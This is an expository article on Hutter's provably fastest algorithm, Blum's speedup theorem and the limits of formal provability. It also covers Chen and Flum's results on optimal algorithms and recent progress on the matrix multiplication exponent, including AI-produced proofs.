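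A's search does not depend on x, so M can save A's progress and resume from there on the next input. M then incurs the overhead c_p only once, however many inputs it handles. B has to recompute the bounds for every new input.

These constants rule out direct use of the algorithm. On any input anyone could try, C would almost certainly finish before A found a useful proof. C would rerun p*, doubling the limit each time, until p* halted, and M would take up to 3.75 times as long as p* alone.

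### Programs without a quick time bound

The theorem is most useful when t_p is quick to compute and close to the real running time of p. Many textbook algorithms have such a bound, since their running time is close to a simple formula in the length of the input. Hutter mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, as a possible exception. A program can provably solve this problem although nobody knows a good, easily computed bound on its running time. A worst-case bound may be easy to compute, but it can be far above the time that p takes on most inputs.

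One exact bound is always available, namely the running time of p itself. To compute it, we can run p on x and count the steps. This takes no longer than running p, if counting is free, so the theorem becomes

time(M, x) ≤ (5 + d_p) × time(p, x) + c_p.

M is still optimal up to a constant factor among provably equivalent programs, but the factor is again huge. It can be much larger than in universal search because the program that counts p's steps needs to contain p. If it contains a full copy, l(t_p) is at least l(p), so for a 100-bit program d_p is at least 40 × 2²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁶¹. But unlike universal search, M does not need a way to check answers.

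### A program that is both short and fast

In the proof of Blum's theorem, each faster program comes later in the list of programs than the one before. For the functions of Helm and Young, the size of a much faster program exceeds every computable bound. Hutter showed that, among provably equivalent programs, greater speed does not require such growth in size.

*Some program computes the same function as p\*, meets the time bound in the theorem above, and is longer than the shortest program provably equivalent to p\* by at most a constant number of bits.*

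The proof runs Hutter's algorithm starting from q, the shortest program provably equivalent to p*, instead of from p*. The resulting program consists of q and the text of the algorithm, whose length does not depend on q. If p is provably equivalent to p*, joining the two proofs gives a proof that p is equivalent to q. The time bound therefore still holds, although c_p changes because the proofs have different lengths.

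Compressing a program thus need not slow it by more than a factor of 5 on large inputs. Beyond that factor, a longer program saves at most a fixed number of steps, provided that its time bound is quick to compute. This number is again of the order of c_p, so a longer program may still be the only practical choice.

To make the statement precise, Hutter had to define the length of a function's shortest description. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Applied to the text of p*, it would count even instructions that never run, because a program that prints the text has to reproduce them. The length of the shortest program that computes the same function as p* avoids this problem, but no algorithm can even approximate it, since no general method decides whether two programs compute the same function.

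The shortest program provably equivalent to p* is easier to approach, because one can list all the programs provably equivalent to p* and keep the shortest found so far. Its length eventually reaches the minimum, although there is no general way to tell when. The theorem therefore shows that a short and fast program exists but does not supply it.

### What the algorithm assumes

Hutter's analysis assumes that a machine can run any program, stop it after a given number of steps and switch between processes without losing speed. If running a program this way always took three times as long as running it directly, the factor of 5 would become 15. If the slowdown grew with the running time, there would be no constant factor.

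A machine without parallel processing can run the three processes in turn, each for a limited time, and then start again with double the time. According to Hutter, this multiplies the time for A and B by at most 4 and does not affect C. M and its rivals must also run on the same machine. Otherwise a rival could use the linear speedup theorem to beat M, which Hutter calls "cheating somewhat anyway".

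The problem must have a formal specification. Satisfiability and computing the digits of π qualify, but recognising a face in a photograph does not, unless someone first defines exactly which pictures show which face. Hutter says the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. For well-specified ones, he considers the need for proofs a mild restriction, because people who invent an algorithm usually prove that it is correct, and often that it is fast.

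The formal system must not prove false statements about programs. If p* is a program that always halts, consistency is enough. Suppose A has found a proof for p and B has computed t_p(x) = 1,000. The system then proves that p halts on x within 1,000 steps with the same output as p*. If this were false, a finite calculation would refute it, and since the system can reproduce any finite calculation, it would be inconsistent. If p* is only a specification, there may be no such calculation, so the system has to be sound for the statements that A looks for.

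Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that if the proof system is consistent, it cannot prove that M is correct. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that a program which always prints 0 is equivalent to p* and halts within one step. A would find this proof, and M could print 0 on inputs where p* takes a long time and the answer is something else. So if M is correct, the system is consistent, and the system can prove this implication. If it could also prove that M is correct, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system.

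M is therefore equivalent to p*, but not provably so, at least in the system that A searches. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (Hutter, 2000), an earlier version of the paper, claimed that the short and fast program was provably equivalent to p*, while the 2002 version claims only that it is equivalent. Sheffield considers the point unimportant in practice, since nobody would knowingly choose inconsistent axioms.

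### Attempts to reduce the constants

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, proposed a simpler algorithm that seems to remove the additive constant. It works in rounds, doubling the time limit each round. In a round with limit t, it examines all proofs of up to log t bits, computes any time bounds they provide and runs the program with the lowest bound for up to t steps. Chedid claims that the total time is at most a constant times l² × t_p(x), where l is the length of the successful proof in bits.

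The derivation assumes that the last round has a limit of at most t_p(x). But the algorithm can't find a proof of 1,000 bits until the limit reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰, however quickly p runs. The assumption therefore excludes exactly the inputs on which finding the proof takes longer than running p. The derivation also assumes that no proof takes longer to check than the successful one, although every round adds longer proofs. Chedid's algorithm thus doesn't improve on Hutter's.

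Hutter suggested replacing the search through all texts with a better theorem prover, which could make the constants smaller, perhaps for a restricted class of problems. He also suggested using transparent proofs, which are proofs rewritten so that a program can check them by reading only a small part. He thought this might reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms, though he called the idea speculative. Faster checking alone seems unlikely to do this, because for a proof of 1,000 bits, checking contributes a factor of roughly a million to c_p, while the number of texts to check contributes a factor of 2¹⁰⁰¹.

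Chedid recalls another approach, Ray Solomonoff's 1985 proposal to let new programs refer to solutions of earlier problems instead of containing them. If a 10-bit reference replaces a 300-bit routine, the program becomes 290 bits shorter and its constant in universal search falls by a factor of 2²⁹⁰.

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, puts this idea into practice for universal search. It spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one, and new programs can also copy and edit earlier solutions. In his experiments, OOPS first learned to print k ones followed by k twos, for k up to 30, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi for up to 30 disks, and solving the 30-disk case takes more than a billion moves. What it had learned made this search about 1,000 times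 faster.

OOPS started with a programming language whose instructions Schmidhuber had chosen partly for these tasks, and it checks solutions by running them. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how much computation a search for proofs would take.

Few papers have built on Hutter's algorithm directly. A related paper, *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (2021), uses a modified universal search to construct a learning method. With enough data, the method's error falls as fast as that of any computable method over a wide range of conditions. The paper describes the method as "more of a theoretical curiosity than a practical tool", since it performs badly on small amounts of data.

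Hutter ended his paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. Universal search, his own algorithm and the fastest known methods for multiplying matrices suggest that it does, but he added that the reason might be "our inability to do better".

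## What happens when Hutter's algorithm is given a function with no fastest program

Hutter's algorithm M accepts any program p* that always halts, so p* can compute one of the functions that have no fastest program. M is then at most a constant factor slower than any program provably equivalent to p*, but by Blum's theorem every program for that function, including M, has a much faster equivalent. Hutter remarks that Blum's theorem shows that the restriction to provable programs is essential. He does not explain why, but the reason follows from applying both theorems to the same function.

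### A true statement that the system cannot prove

Let f have speedup by the margin r(m) = m², measured in running time, and let p* be a program that computes f. Suppose also that the running time of every program for f grows without limit, as it does for the functions in the proof of Blum's theorem. (Otherwise a function that takes one step to compute would count as having speedup by this margin, because 1² = 1.) Choose any sound formal system for M to search. The derivation is as follows:

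1. The system is sound, so M computes f. Let T be its running time.
2. By Blum's theorem, some program q also computes f, in time S, with S(n)² ≤ T(n) almost everywhere.
3. Suppose the system can prove that q is equivalent to p*. The running time of q can serve as its own time bound, so Hutter's theorem gives T(n) ≤ a × S(n) + b for some constants a and b.
4. It follows that S(n)² ≤ a × S(n) + b almost everywhere. This is false whenever S(n) is greater than a + b, and S grows without limit.

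The assumption in step 3 is therefore false. The statement "q computes the same function as p*" is true, but the system cannot prove it. The constants a and b may be so large that the contradiction appears only on enormous inputs, but it always appears. If M lost more than a constant factor by switching between processes, a larger margin than squaring would give the same result.

The argument does not depend on how Hutter's algorithm divides its time. A program can list all the programs provably equivalent to p*, and every program on the list computes f. Blum's 1967 result about lists implies that, for a large enough margin r, some program computes f and no program on the list is r-faster than it.

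### What the system cannot prove about f

The construction of f eventually cancels some number v of the first k programs. A fast program for f ignores all k once the construction has cancelled those v. To prove the fast program correct, it is enough to prove that the construction cancels those v programs and never cancels the other k − v.

Cancellations are easy to prove. We can run the construction up to the input on which it cancels a program, and a system with enough arithmetic can turn this finite run into a proof. No finite run can show that the construction never cancels a given program, because that claim covers all inputs, but a proof may still exist. In the invented run used earlier, program 1 never halts. If it only jumps back to its first instruction, the system can easily prove that the construction never cancels it.

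But suppose that some program i ignores its input and checks all texts in order of length until it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in the system that M searches. If it finds one, it prints 0 and halts. The system is consistent, so program i never halts and the construction never cancels it. If program i did halt, it would take the same number of steps on every input, so it would eventually fall below its limit and be cancelled. A proof in the system that program i is never cancelled would therefore give a proof that it never halts. The system would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

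The literal procedure for f therefore runs program i on every large input, up to an enormous limit, in case it finds a contradiction. A program that never runs program i gives the same answers without this work.

### Where provable speedups stop

Van Emde Boas's version of the construction works directly for running time and lets us calculate a bound on provable speedups. Program i has the limit C(n − i), and if it computes f, it takes more than C(n − i) steps on every input from i onwards. We say that a program for f reaches level k if it takes at most C(n − k) steps on all but finitely many inputs. The literal procedure reaches level 0, and for every k some program reaches level k.

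M computes f, so it has some index j in the list and takes more than C(n − j) steps. By Hutter's bound, a provable program that takes S(n) steps must satisfy

a × S(n) + b > C(n − j) > C(n − j − 1)².

Once C(n − j − 1) > a + b, this implies S(n) > C(n − j − 1), so no program provably equivalent to p* reaches level j + 1.

We can find j by writing out M and looking up its position in the list, but j is too large to be informative. If the list is ordered by length and M is 10,000 bits long, j has about 3,000 digits.

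The bound also shows which proof is missing. For k = j + 1 there are j + 2 candidate programs, each storing a different number from 0 to j + 1. The candidate that stores the correct v is r-faster than M, so the system cannot prove it correct. Therefore at least one of the first j + 1 programs is never cancelled by the construction, but the system cannot prove this.

Researchers studied the speed of provably equivalent programs long before Hutter's algorithm, for example in Young's *Optimization among provably equivalent programs* (1977). Akerlind concluded in a thesis on the same subject that, for many natural questions about the complexity of algorithms, what one can formally prove "falls unpleasantly short of what is actually true."

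### Stronger systems

The statement that q is equivalent to p* is true, so the system stays sound if we add the statement as an axiom. This makes M much faster. With the original system, M takes at least S(n)² steps, but with the enlarged system it is at most a constant factor slower than q.

But the derivation also applies to the enlarged system, and it gives a new program that is much faster than the new M. We can add another axiom and repeat the process as often as we like, provided each axiom is true. No general procedure can remove the limit by choosing true axioms forever. If a program could list all the axioms in such an endless sequence, the original system together with those axioms would be a single formal system with its own limit.

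Chen, Flum and Müller, in *Consistency and Optimality*, prove that no formal system can settle all such questions. They consider decision problems, where the answer to each input is yes or no, and show that for any problem that a program can decide, no sound system proves every true statement of the form "program A decides this problem". For any program Z, they construct two others:

- One program checks whether its input is a complete record of a halting run of Z. If so, it gives the wrong answer, and otherwise it gives the right one. It decides the problem exactly when Z never halts.
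- The other program runs Z until it halts and then gives the right answer. It decides the problem exactly when Z halts.

A sound system that proved every true statement of this form would prove exactly one of these programs correct, so listing its theorems would solve the halting problem.

Even the problem of deciding whether a number is even has programs whose equivalence cannot be proved, so unprovable equivalences alone do not prevent a problem from having a fastest program. They matter if programs that cannot be proved correct are faster than all those that can. Chen and colleagues count one program as being as fast as another if its running time is at most a polynomial in the other's running time and the length of the input. They call a system almost complete for a problem if, for every program that decides it, the system proves the correctness of some program that is as fast.

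A problem has an optimal program, in this polynomial sense, exactly when some sound system is almost complete for it. If A is an optimal program, the system whose only axiom is "A decides this problem" is almost complete. Given an almost complete system, an algorithm that runs all programs the system proves correct in parallel is optimal. For the even numbers, a system that proves one quick test correct is almost complete. No sound system is almost complete for Blum's functions, because their quadratic speedup can be repeated until it exceeds any polynomial.

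### What it takes to prove Hutter's algorithm correct

Van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that M, like q, is equivalent to p* but not provably so. M is correct if the system is consistent, so adding an axiom that the system is consistent makes M's equivalence to p* provable. The same axiom does not necessarily make q's equivalence provable.

Chen and colleagues turned this into an exact result, answering a question from the logician Sy-David Friedman. For a problem that no program decides in polynomial time, and a system that contains a certain finite set of true axioms, they use the system to construct an algorithm that is as fast as any program the system proves correct. They show that a stronger system proves this algorithm correct exactly when it proves that the original system is consistent.

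The algorithm runs each provable program in parallel with one known to be correct and returns the first answer. As with M, the algorithm is correct if the system is consistent, because a wrong first answer from a provable program would mean the system is inconsistent.

The proof system's consistency is also necessary. An inconsistent system would prove even that a program accepting every input in its first step is correct. Hutter's algorithm would then have to be as fast as that program, so it would run in polynomial time. Since no polynomial-time program decides the problem, it would give wrong answers on some inputs.

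The extra axiom is needed whichever algorithm we choose. If a stronger system proves that some algorithm decides the problem and is as fast as every algorithm the original system proves correct, then the stronger system also proves that the original one is consistent.

### Incompleteness from optimal algorithms

Van Emde Boas used Gödel's theorem to show that M is not provably correct. Chen and Flum argue in the opposite direction, proving both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems from facts about fast algorithms.

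One example is a problem due to Stockmeyer. A program accepts an input if it halts and answers yes. Stockmeyer's set consists of the programs that do not accept their own text within 2^l steps, where l is the length of that text. An algorithm can decide whether a program is in the set by running it on its own text for 2^l steps and checking whether it accepts.

Suppose a program B accepts exactly the members of this set. If B were not a member, it would not accept its own text, which would make it a member. So B is a member and accepts its own text, and by the definition of the set it must take more than 2^l steps to do so.

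Adding useless instructions to B produces longer versions that behave exactly like B and take the same number of steps. B therefore also takes more than 2^l steps on the text of each longer version, where l is that version's length. A program B′ can first check whether its input is one of these versions, accept if it is, and otherwise run B. On a 1,000-bit version, B takes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, while B′ needs only polynomial time.

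We can write down B′ for any B, so this speedup is effective. It does not contradict Blum's theorem on effective speedup, because B′ is faster only on the padded versions of B. These make up infinitely many inputs, but not almost all.

Chen and Flum apply Levin's universal search to any sound system with enough arithmetic. The resulting algorithm, O, accepts Stockmeyer's set as fast, up to a polynomial, as any program the system proves to accept it. Another program, O′, accepts the set and is much faster than O on infinitely many inputs. If the system could prove that O′ accepts the set, O would be as fast as O′ up to a polynomial. The statement that O′ accepts the set is therefore true but unprovable in the system, which gives Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for sound systems.

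The second theorem needs one more step. The system can prove that if O is correct, then O′ is correct, because the argument is simple enough. It cannot prove that O′ is correct, so it cannot prove that O is correct either. But it can prove that if the system is consistent, then O is correct. The system therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

Like the proof of the first theorem, the derivation from Blum's theorem starts with an algorithm that is as fast as every provable program, finds a faster program and concludes that the faster program is not provable. Chen and Flum can write down their unprovable statement because they have a procedure that produces O′ from O. For Blum's function, we can only write down j + 2 statements, one for each candidate, and know that at least one is true and unprovable. The advantage of Blum's function is that q is faster than M on almost all inputs. Blum's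 function does not give the second theorem in the same way, because we have no general method for deriving the correctness of q from that of M.

Adding the axiom that the system is consistent makes O provable, and therefore O′. The search with the enlarged system is then faster than O on infinitely many inputs. For Blum's function, the same axiom allows a provable program to ignore program i, which searches for contradictions. This may not help much, because the provable program may still have to run an earlier program in the list up to a much higher limit if the system cannot rule out that program's cancellation.

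### Whether there is a fastest provable program

Provable speedups of f stop at some level, so f has a fastest provable program if we compare programs by the levels they reach. Provable programs reach level 0 but never level j + 1, so there is a highest level that any of them reaches. A provable program at this level is the fastest in the sense that no provable program reaches the next one.

It is less clear when we ignore only constant factors. M is then as fast as every provable program, but M is not provable in the system it searches. Some provable program may be as fast as M, although the argument does not show this.

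For Stockmeyer's problem the claim is false, even if we ignore polynomial factors. Whenever the system proves a program B correct, it also proves correct a program B′ that is much faster on infinitely many inputs, so there is no fastest program among those it can prove correct. O is as fast as all of them, but the system cannot prove O correct.

Chen and colleagues state a version for ordinary mathematics. If standard set theory is consistent, some problem has no optimal program but does have a program that decides it as fast as any program that set theory proves correct. "As fast as any provable program" is a safer description of such a program than "the fastest provable program".

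### Gödel's speedup of proofs

In 1936 Gödel observed that strengthening a formal system can shorten proofs. Adding a statement that the system can neither prove nor refute gives new theorems, and also much shorter proofs of some old ones. Van Emde Boas, following work by Michael Arbib, concludes that this shortening has a much simpler cause than Blum's speedup.

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's version shows the cause. Let A be the new axiom, and suppose that no program can decide which statements follow from the original system together with "not A". For any statement B, the enlarged system proves "A or B" in a few lines, because A is an axiom. The original system proves "A or B" exactly when B follows from the original system together with "not A".

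Suppose some computable function bounded the length of the original system's shortest proof of a theorem in terms of the length of its shortest proof in the enlarged system. We could then find out whether the original system proves "A or B" by checking every text up to the bound. This would decide which statements follow from the original system together with "not A", which no program can do. So for any computable margin, the enlarged system shortens the proofs of infinitely many old theorems by more than that margin.

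To compare this with Blum's theorem, van Emde Boas treats a formal system as a program that halts on exactly the statements it proves, with the length of the shortest proof as its complexity. The enlarged system proves more statements, so it corresponds to a program for a different function, whereas Blum's theorem compares programs for the same function. The enlarged system is also not guaranteed to give shorter proofs for almost all of the old theorems.

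He thinks speedup on infinitely many inputs is a closer analogy. Systems such as arithmetic can be extended so that infinitely many theorems get much shorter proofs, without adding any new theorems in the original language. He considers it highly unlikely that the theorems of any interesting system have speedup almost everywhere, as Blum's functions do.

A new axiom that shortens proofs helps Hutter's algorithm M by reducing the constant c_p. But if p was already provable, M saves at most a fixed number of steps on any input. M gains more than that on large inputs only if the axiom makes a faster program provable.

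## Whether natural problems lack a fastest algorithm

Blum constructed his functions to have speedup, and they have no other use. Whether problems from other fields also lack a fastest program depends on the problem and the kind of speedup. Matrix multiplication is a much-studied candidate, and researchers have found faster and faster methods for it since 1969.

### Strassen's schemes

A matrix is a table of numbers. The product of two matrices with n rows and n columns is a matrix of the same size. Each of its n² entries is a sum of n products, so the school method takes n³ multiplications.

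In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough for 2 × 2 matrices, where the school method needs eight. Write A₂₁ for the entry of matrix A in row 2 and column 1, and so on. Two of Strassen's seven products are

(A₂₁ + A₂₂) × B₁₁ and A₂₂ × (B₂₁ − B₁₁).

Their sum is A₂₁B₁₁ + A₂₂B₂₁, the bottom left entry of the product, because the A₂₂B₁₁ terms cancel. The other three entries are also sums and differences of the seven products.

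Strassen's formulas never swap the two factors in a multiplication, so the entries can themselves be matrices. To multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the algorithm divides each into four blocks, does seven block multiplications, and handles each of those the same way until only single numbers remain. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives the totals as 1,073,741,824 multiplications for the school method and 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249 for Strassen's. Each doubling of n multiplies the work by seven, so the running time grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

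A Strassen-type scheme is a formula for multiplying v × v matrices using r multiplications. Applying it recursively to n × n matrices takes time proportional to n^a, where a = log r / log v. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who works on these methods, explains in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that it is hard to see directly the best way to multiply 100 × 100 matrices, but that a fast method for small matrices can be used to build one for large matrices.

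The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the infimum of the exponents that such schemes achieve, which means the largest number that none of them goes below. A set need not contain its infimum. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have infimum 0, although 0 is not among them.

Coppersmith and Winograd proved in 1982 that no Strassen-type scheme achieves ω. For every such scheme, another has a strictly lower exponent, so there is no best one, as Monroe (2009) notes in *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*.

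These speedups are far smaller than Blum's. Any program needs at least n² steps to write down the product of two n × n matrices, and the school method takes fewer than 2n³ operations, so no program can beat the school method by the margin r(m) = m² on large matrices.

Unlike the faster programs for Blum's functions, a better scheme can always be found, at least in principle. A scheme is a finite list of coefficients. To check one for v × v matrices, a program multiplies out the formulas and compares v⁶ coefficients, or 64 for 2 × 2 matrices. It can go through all lists of fractions until it reaches a correct scheme with a lower exponent, which must exist by Coppersmith and Winograd's theorem. This is consistent with Blum's theorem on effective speedup, which applies only to speedups by a large margin and to procedures that work on every program for the function.

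### The best known exponent

For decades the record bounds came from the laser method, which Strassen invented and Coppersmith and Winograd used to reach 2.376 in 1990. By 2025 the bound was 2.371339. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reduced it to 2.371177 by reformulating the method's central optimisation problem and solving it with an algorithm they had refined with AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the exponent by a further 0.00001776. If the constant factors were equal, this improvement would halve the running time only for matrices whose number of rows has about 17,000 digits.

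In October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. One of them proves that ω is at most 2.25. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the 13-page proof shows that suitable schemes exist without constructing any.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) soon gave their own version of the proof in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. OpenAI had proved the bound for complex numbers, and the new version covers every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. The paper also proves that no combination of the ingredients in the proof can give an exponent below 9/4, though other methods might.

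Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then constructed explicit schemes. He starts with a way to multiply one polynomial A by c + 1 others, P₁ to P with index c + 1, using only c multiplications:

1. Multiply A by each of the c differences Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, where z is the variable.
2. Multiply the jth result by z^(j−1) and add everything up. All the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves A × P₁ minus z^c times the product of A and the last polynomial.
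3. If c is large enough, these two terms do not overlap, so one can read off A × P₁. The differences then give the other products one after another.

The two remaining terms have a gap between them, and Pass, following OpenAI, uses the gap to fit in part of one more product. He thus gets c + 2 results from c multiplications, at the price of slightly longer polynomials. The link to matrices is that multiplying a constant by a polynomial with b coefficients is the same as multiplying a number by a row of b numbers, which is a small matrix product. By repeating the trick in many variables, Pass obtains schemes with any exponent above

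(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This is about 2.367 for c = 10, 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows, so every scheme in the family has a better successor. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. Two papers from November 2026, *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, also address the bound, so it no longer depends on OpenAI's manuscript alone.

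On 24 November 2026 OpenAI claimed a matching lower bound, which would make ω exactly 9/4. According to iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the claim is that any fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that multiplies two n × n matrices contains at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are free. The proof is by contradiction. Faster matrix multiplication would make it possible to check several lists for repeated entries with less computation than a known lower bound allows.

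The lower bound still needs independent review. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts, which Xataka attributes to a sign error. According to thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, none of the three had a proof in Lean. The lower bound has one, but iXBT reports that the Lean proof covers only calculations without division. This restriction matters little for ω, which Amanov and colleagues define through schemes that use no division, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The lower bound also conflicts directly with *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (2026), an October preprint that claims to prove ω = 2, so at least one of the two claims is wrong.

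Even if ω is exactly 9/4, there may be no fastest program. For every positive γ, Pass has an algorithm that takes at most a constant times n^(9/4 + γ) operations, but the constant may grow without limit as γ shrinks. A program that took at most a constant times n^(9/4) would be optimal up to a constant factor. Coppersmith and Winograd's theorem shows only that no single scheme gives such a program.

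### One program that beats every scheme

Hutter used matrix multiplication as the example for his algorithm M, partly because universal search handles it badly. He knew of no way to check a product that was quicker than the fast multiplication methods themselves. (A much quicker check exists if one accepts a small probability of error.)

Every Strassen-type scheme comes with the proofs that M needs, since any formal system with enough arithmetic can prove the following:

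1. The scheme's formulas are correct. This is the finite comparison of v⁶ coefficients.
2. Repeated use of the scheme gives the right product for every n. One adds rows and columns of zeros until n is a power of v, and the proof is by induction on the number of times one divides the matrices into blocks.
3. The program takes at most C × n^a steps for some constant C. A multiplication of size n consists of r multiplications of size n/v and a fixed multiple of n² additions. Since r is always greater than v², the multiplications dominate, and the total over all levels has this form.

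If we treat each arithmetic operation as one step, Hutter's theorem gives

time(M) ≤ 5C × n^a + (a constant) × (log n)² + c_p.

M's running time is therefore at most five times the bound for any scheme, plus an additive cost that hardly grows. But by Coppersmith and Winograd's theorem, for any scheme with exponent a there is another with a lower exponent b, and the same limit holds for that one. The ratio of M's time to n^a therefore falls towards zero at least as fast as n^(b − a), so M eventually beats every individual scheme by a growing factor. M can do this because it can use different schemes for different sizes. *Fast Multipoint-Evaluation of Bivariate Polynomials* notes that the definition of ω also allows the scheme to vary with size.

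A simpler program is enough if we only want to beat the schemes. Given two n × n matrices, it spends n² steps listing correct schemes with their bounds, then uses the scheme with the lowest bound for this n. It reaches any given scheme, with bound C × n^a, after a fixed number of steps, so for large enough n its total time is at most about n² + C × n^a. Since a is greater than 2, the time spent searching is negligible for large matrices.

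Hutter remarked that if some provable program of any other kind takes time proportional to n² log n, M is at most five times slower on large matrices, even though nobody knows the program. If OpenAI's lower bound holds, no such program exists.

If no program for matrix multiplication is optimal up to a constant factor, then M is not optimal either, and some correct program beats it by more than any constant factor on infinitely many inputs. By the argument in the previous section, the system that M searches cannot prove this program correct. If M searches standard set theory, even an infinite sequence of ever faster algorithms, all with ordinary mathematical proofs, would not show that matrix multiplication lacks a fastest program, because M would be as fast as each of them up to a constant factor.

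Monroe reports that some researchers nevertheless suspect that matrix and integer multiplication both have a slight speedup, and cites a private communication from Blum, among others. He thinks the suspicion partly reflects the large number of known algorithms, about 18 for matrices and 13 for integers. OpenAI's October release also includes a claimed improvement for integers, which thezvi describes as asymptotic and impractical. A long list of improvements is weak evidence of speedup, since it would also appear if a fastest program existed and nobody had found it yet.

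### Finding a solution and recognising that one exists

Levin's universal search finds a solution to a satisfiable formula as fast as any program can, up to a constant factor and the time for checking. This does not establish that there is a fastest algorithm for recognising satisfiable formulas, because a program may be able to tell that a formula has a solution without finding one.

Chen and Flum present a result of Verbitsky that partly closes this gap. Suppose a program B accepts exactly the satisfiable formulas. Another program can then find a solution by setting the first variable to true in one copy of the formula and to false in another, running B on both copies in parallel, and keeping the copy that B accepts first. Repeating this for each remaining variable gives a full solution. Universal search is therefore at most polynomially slower than B's worst time on satisfiable formulas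 of the same length or shorter. It may still be much slower than B on a particular formula, because B may accept that formula quickly but take a long time on the copies.

Factorising shows how this can happen. For a given 600-digit number, one can write a formula that is satisfied only when certain variables are the binary digits of the number's prime factors. Every whole number greater than 1 has prime factors, so all formulas of this form are satisfiable, and a program can accept them as soon as it recognises the form. Finding a solution, however, means factorising the number.

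Chen and Flum turn this idea into a proof that universal search is not the best way to recognise satisfiable formulas. They assume that some problem has no polynomial-time program even though both its "yes" and "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. For each input x, they write a formula encoding the claim that one of the two answers has a short proof. These formulas are always satisfiable and easy to recognise, but each solution reveals the answer for x. If universal search handled all of them in polynomial time, it would solve the original problem in polynomial time too, contrary to the assumption.

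We could add a rule that accepts these formulas immediately and leave the rest to universal search. But other families of formulas may be satisfiable for other reasons, and each would need its own rule. It is an open question whether one program can be as fast, up to a polynomial, as every program extended with such rules.

### Proof systems and logical tautologies

A tautology is a formula that is true whatever values its variables have, such as "X or not X". A truth table for 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every tautology. Universal search does not directly help, because a tautology may have no short proof for it to find.

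Complexity theorists define proofs broadly. A proof system for tautologies is a polynomial-time program P that outputs a tautology on every input and outputs every tautology on at least one input. If P outputs y on input x, x counts as a proof of y. For example, P can check whether x is a correct textbook derivation, output its last line if it is, and output "X or not X" otherwise.

A proof system P is p-optimal if, for every other proof system, some polynomial-time program translates that system's proofs into proofs in P. No other system can then have proofs that are more than polynomially shorter.

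In 1989 Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák connected these systems with fast algorithms:

*Tautologies have a p-optimal proof system exactly when some program recognises them as fast as any other, up to a polynomial.*

Speed here matters only on tautologies, so the program may run forever on other formulas.

Suppose first that P is a p-optimal proof system. Universal search can then look for a P-proof of a formula y, because running P checks each candidate quickly. Let B be any program that accepts exactly the tautologies. When B accepts y, the record of its run is a proof of y in a proof system based on B. Because P is p-optimal, some program translates this record into a P-proof in polynomial time. Universal search tries every program, including the one that runs B and then translates the record, so it is at most polynomially slower than B on tautologies.

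Conversely, suppose that a program A recognises tautologies as fast as any other, and let Q be any proof system. For each length n, let a formula express that Q never outputs a non-tautology on an input of length n. This formula is a tautology because Q is a proof system. For a fixed Q, these formulas are easy to recognise, so another program for tautologies could accept them in polynomial time, and A must therefore do so too. In the new proof system, a proof consists of Q, a proof in Q and the record of the run in which A accepts the formula for the length of the proof in Q. Checking the record confirms that the output of Q is a tautology. Since this works for every Q, the new system is p-optimal.

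The construction resembles Hutter's algorithm, except that the evidence that a competing algorithm is correct comes from A and not from a formal system fixed in advance.

Chen and Flum's 2014 survey described the existence of p-optimal proof systems as open, both for tautologies and for satisfiable formulas. No answer seems to have appeared by late 2026. A proof that tautologies have none would imply P ≠ NP, because if P were equal to NP, some polynomial-time program would recognise tautologies, and no program could be more than polynomially faster. The closest result that thezvi describes in OpenAI's October release concerns the unique games problem, which is related to P versus NP but does not settle it.

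### Monroe's equivalence

Monroe extended the question from tautologies to other coNP-complete problems. A problem is coNP-complete if its "no" answers have short, checkable proofs and every other problem with this property reduces to it in polynomial time. He says that if one paddable coNP-complete problem has superpolynomial speedup, then all of them do. A problem has this speedup if, for every program that accepts its "yes" inputs, another such program is faster by more than any polynomial on infinitely many inputs and at most polynomially slower on the rest.

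A problem is paddable if one can attach extra text to an input without changing the answer, and quickly recover the text afterwards. For tautologies, one can use "X or not X" for 1 and "not X or X" for 0, and attach the text 101 to a formula by joining the three corresponding clauses to it with "and". All known coNP-complete problems are paddable.

If a paddable coNP-complete problem K has an optimal program A, then every other coNP-complete problem L has an optimal program too. Translate each input y of L into an input of K and attach y to the result. Running A on the translation gives a program for L. If some program B for L were much faster, a new program for K could recognise translated inputs, read off y and run B on it. The new program would be much faster than A on these inputs, which contradicts the optimality of A. Speedup for L therefore implies speedup for K.

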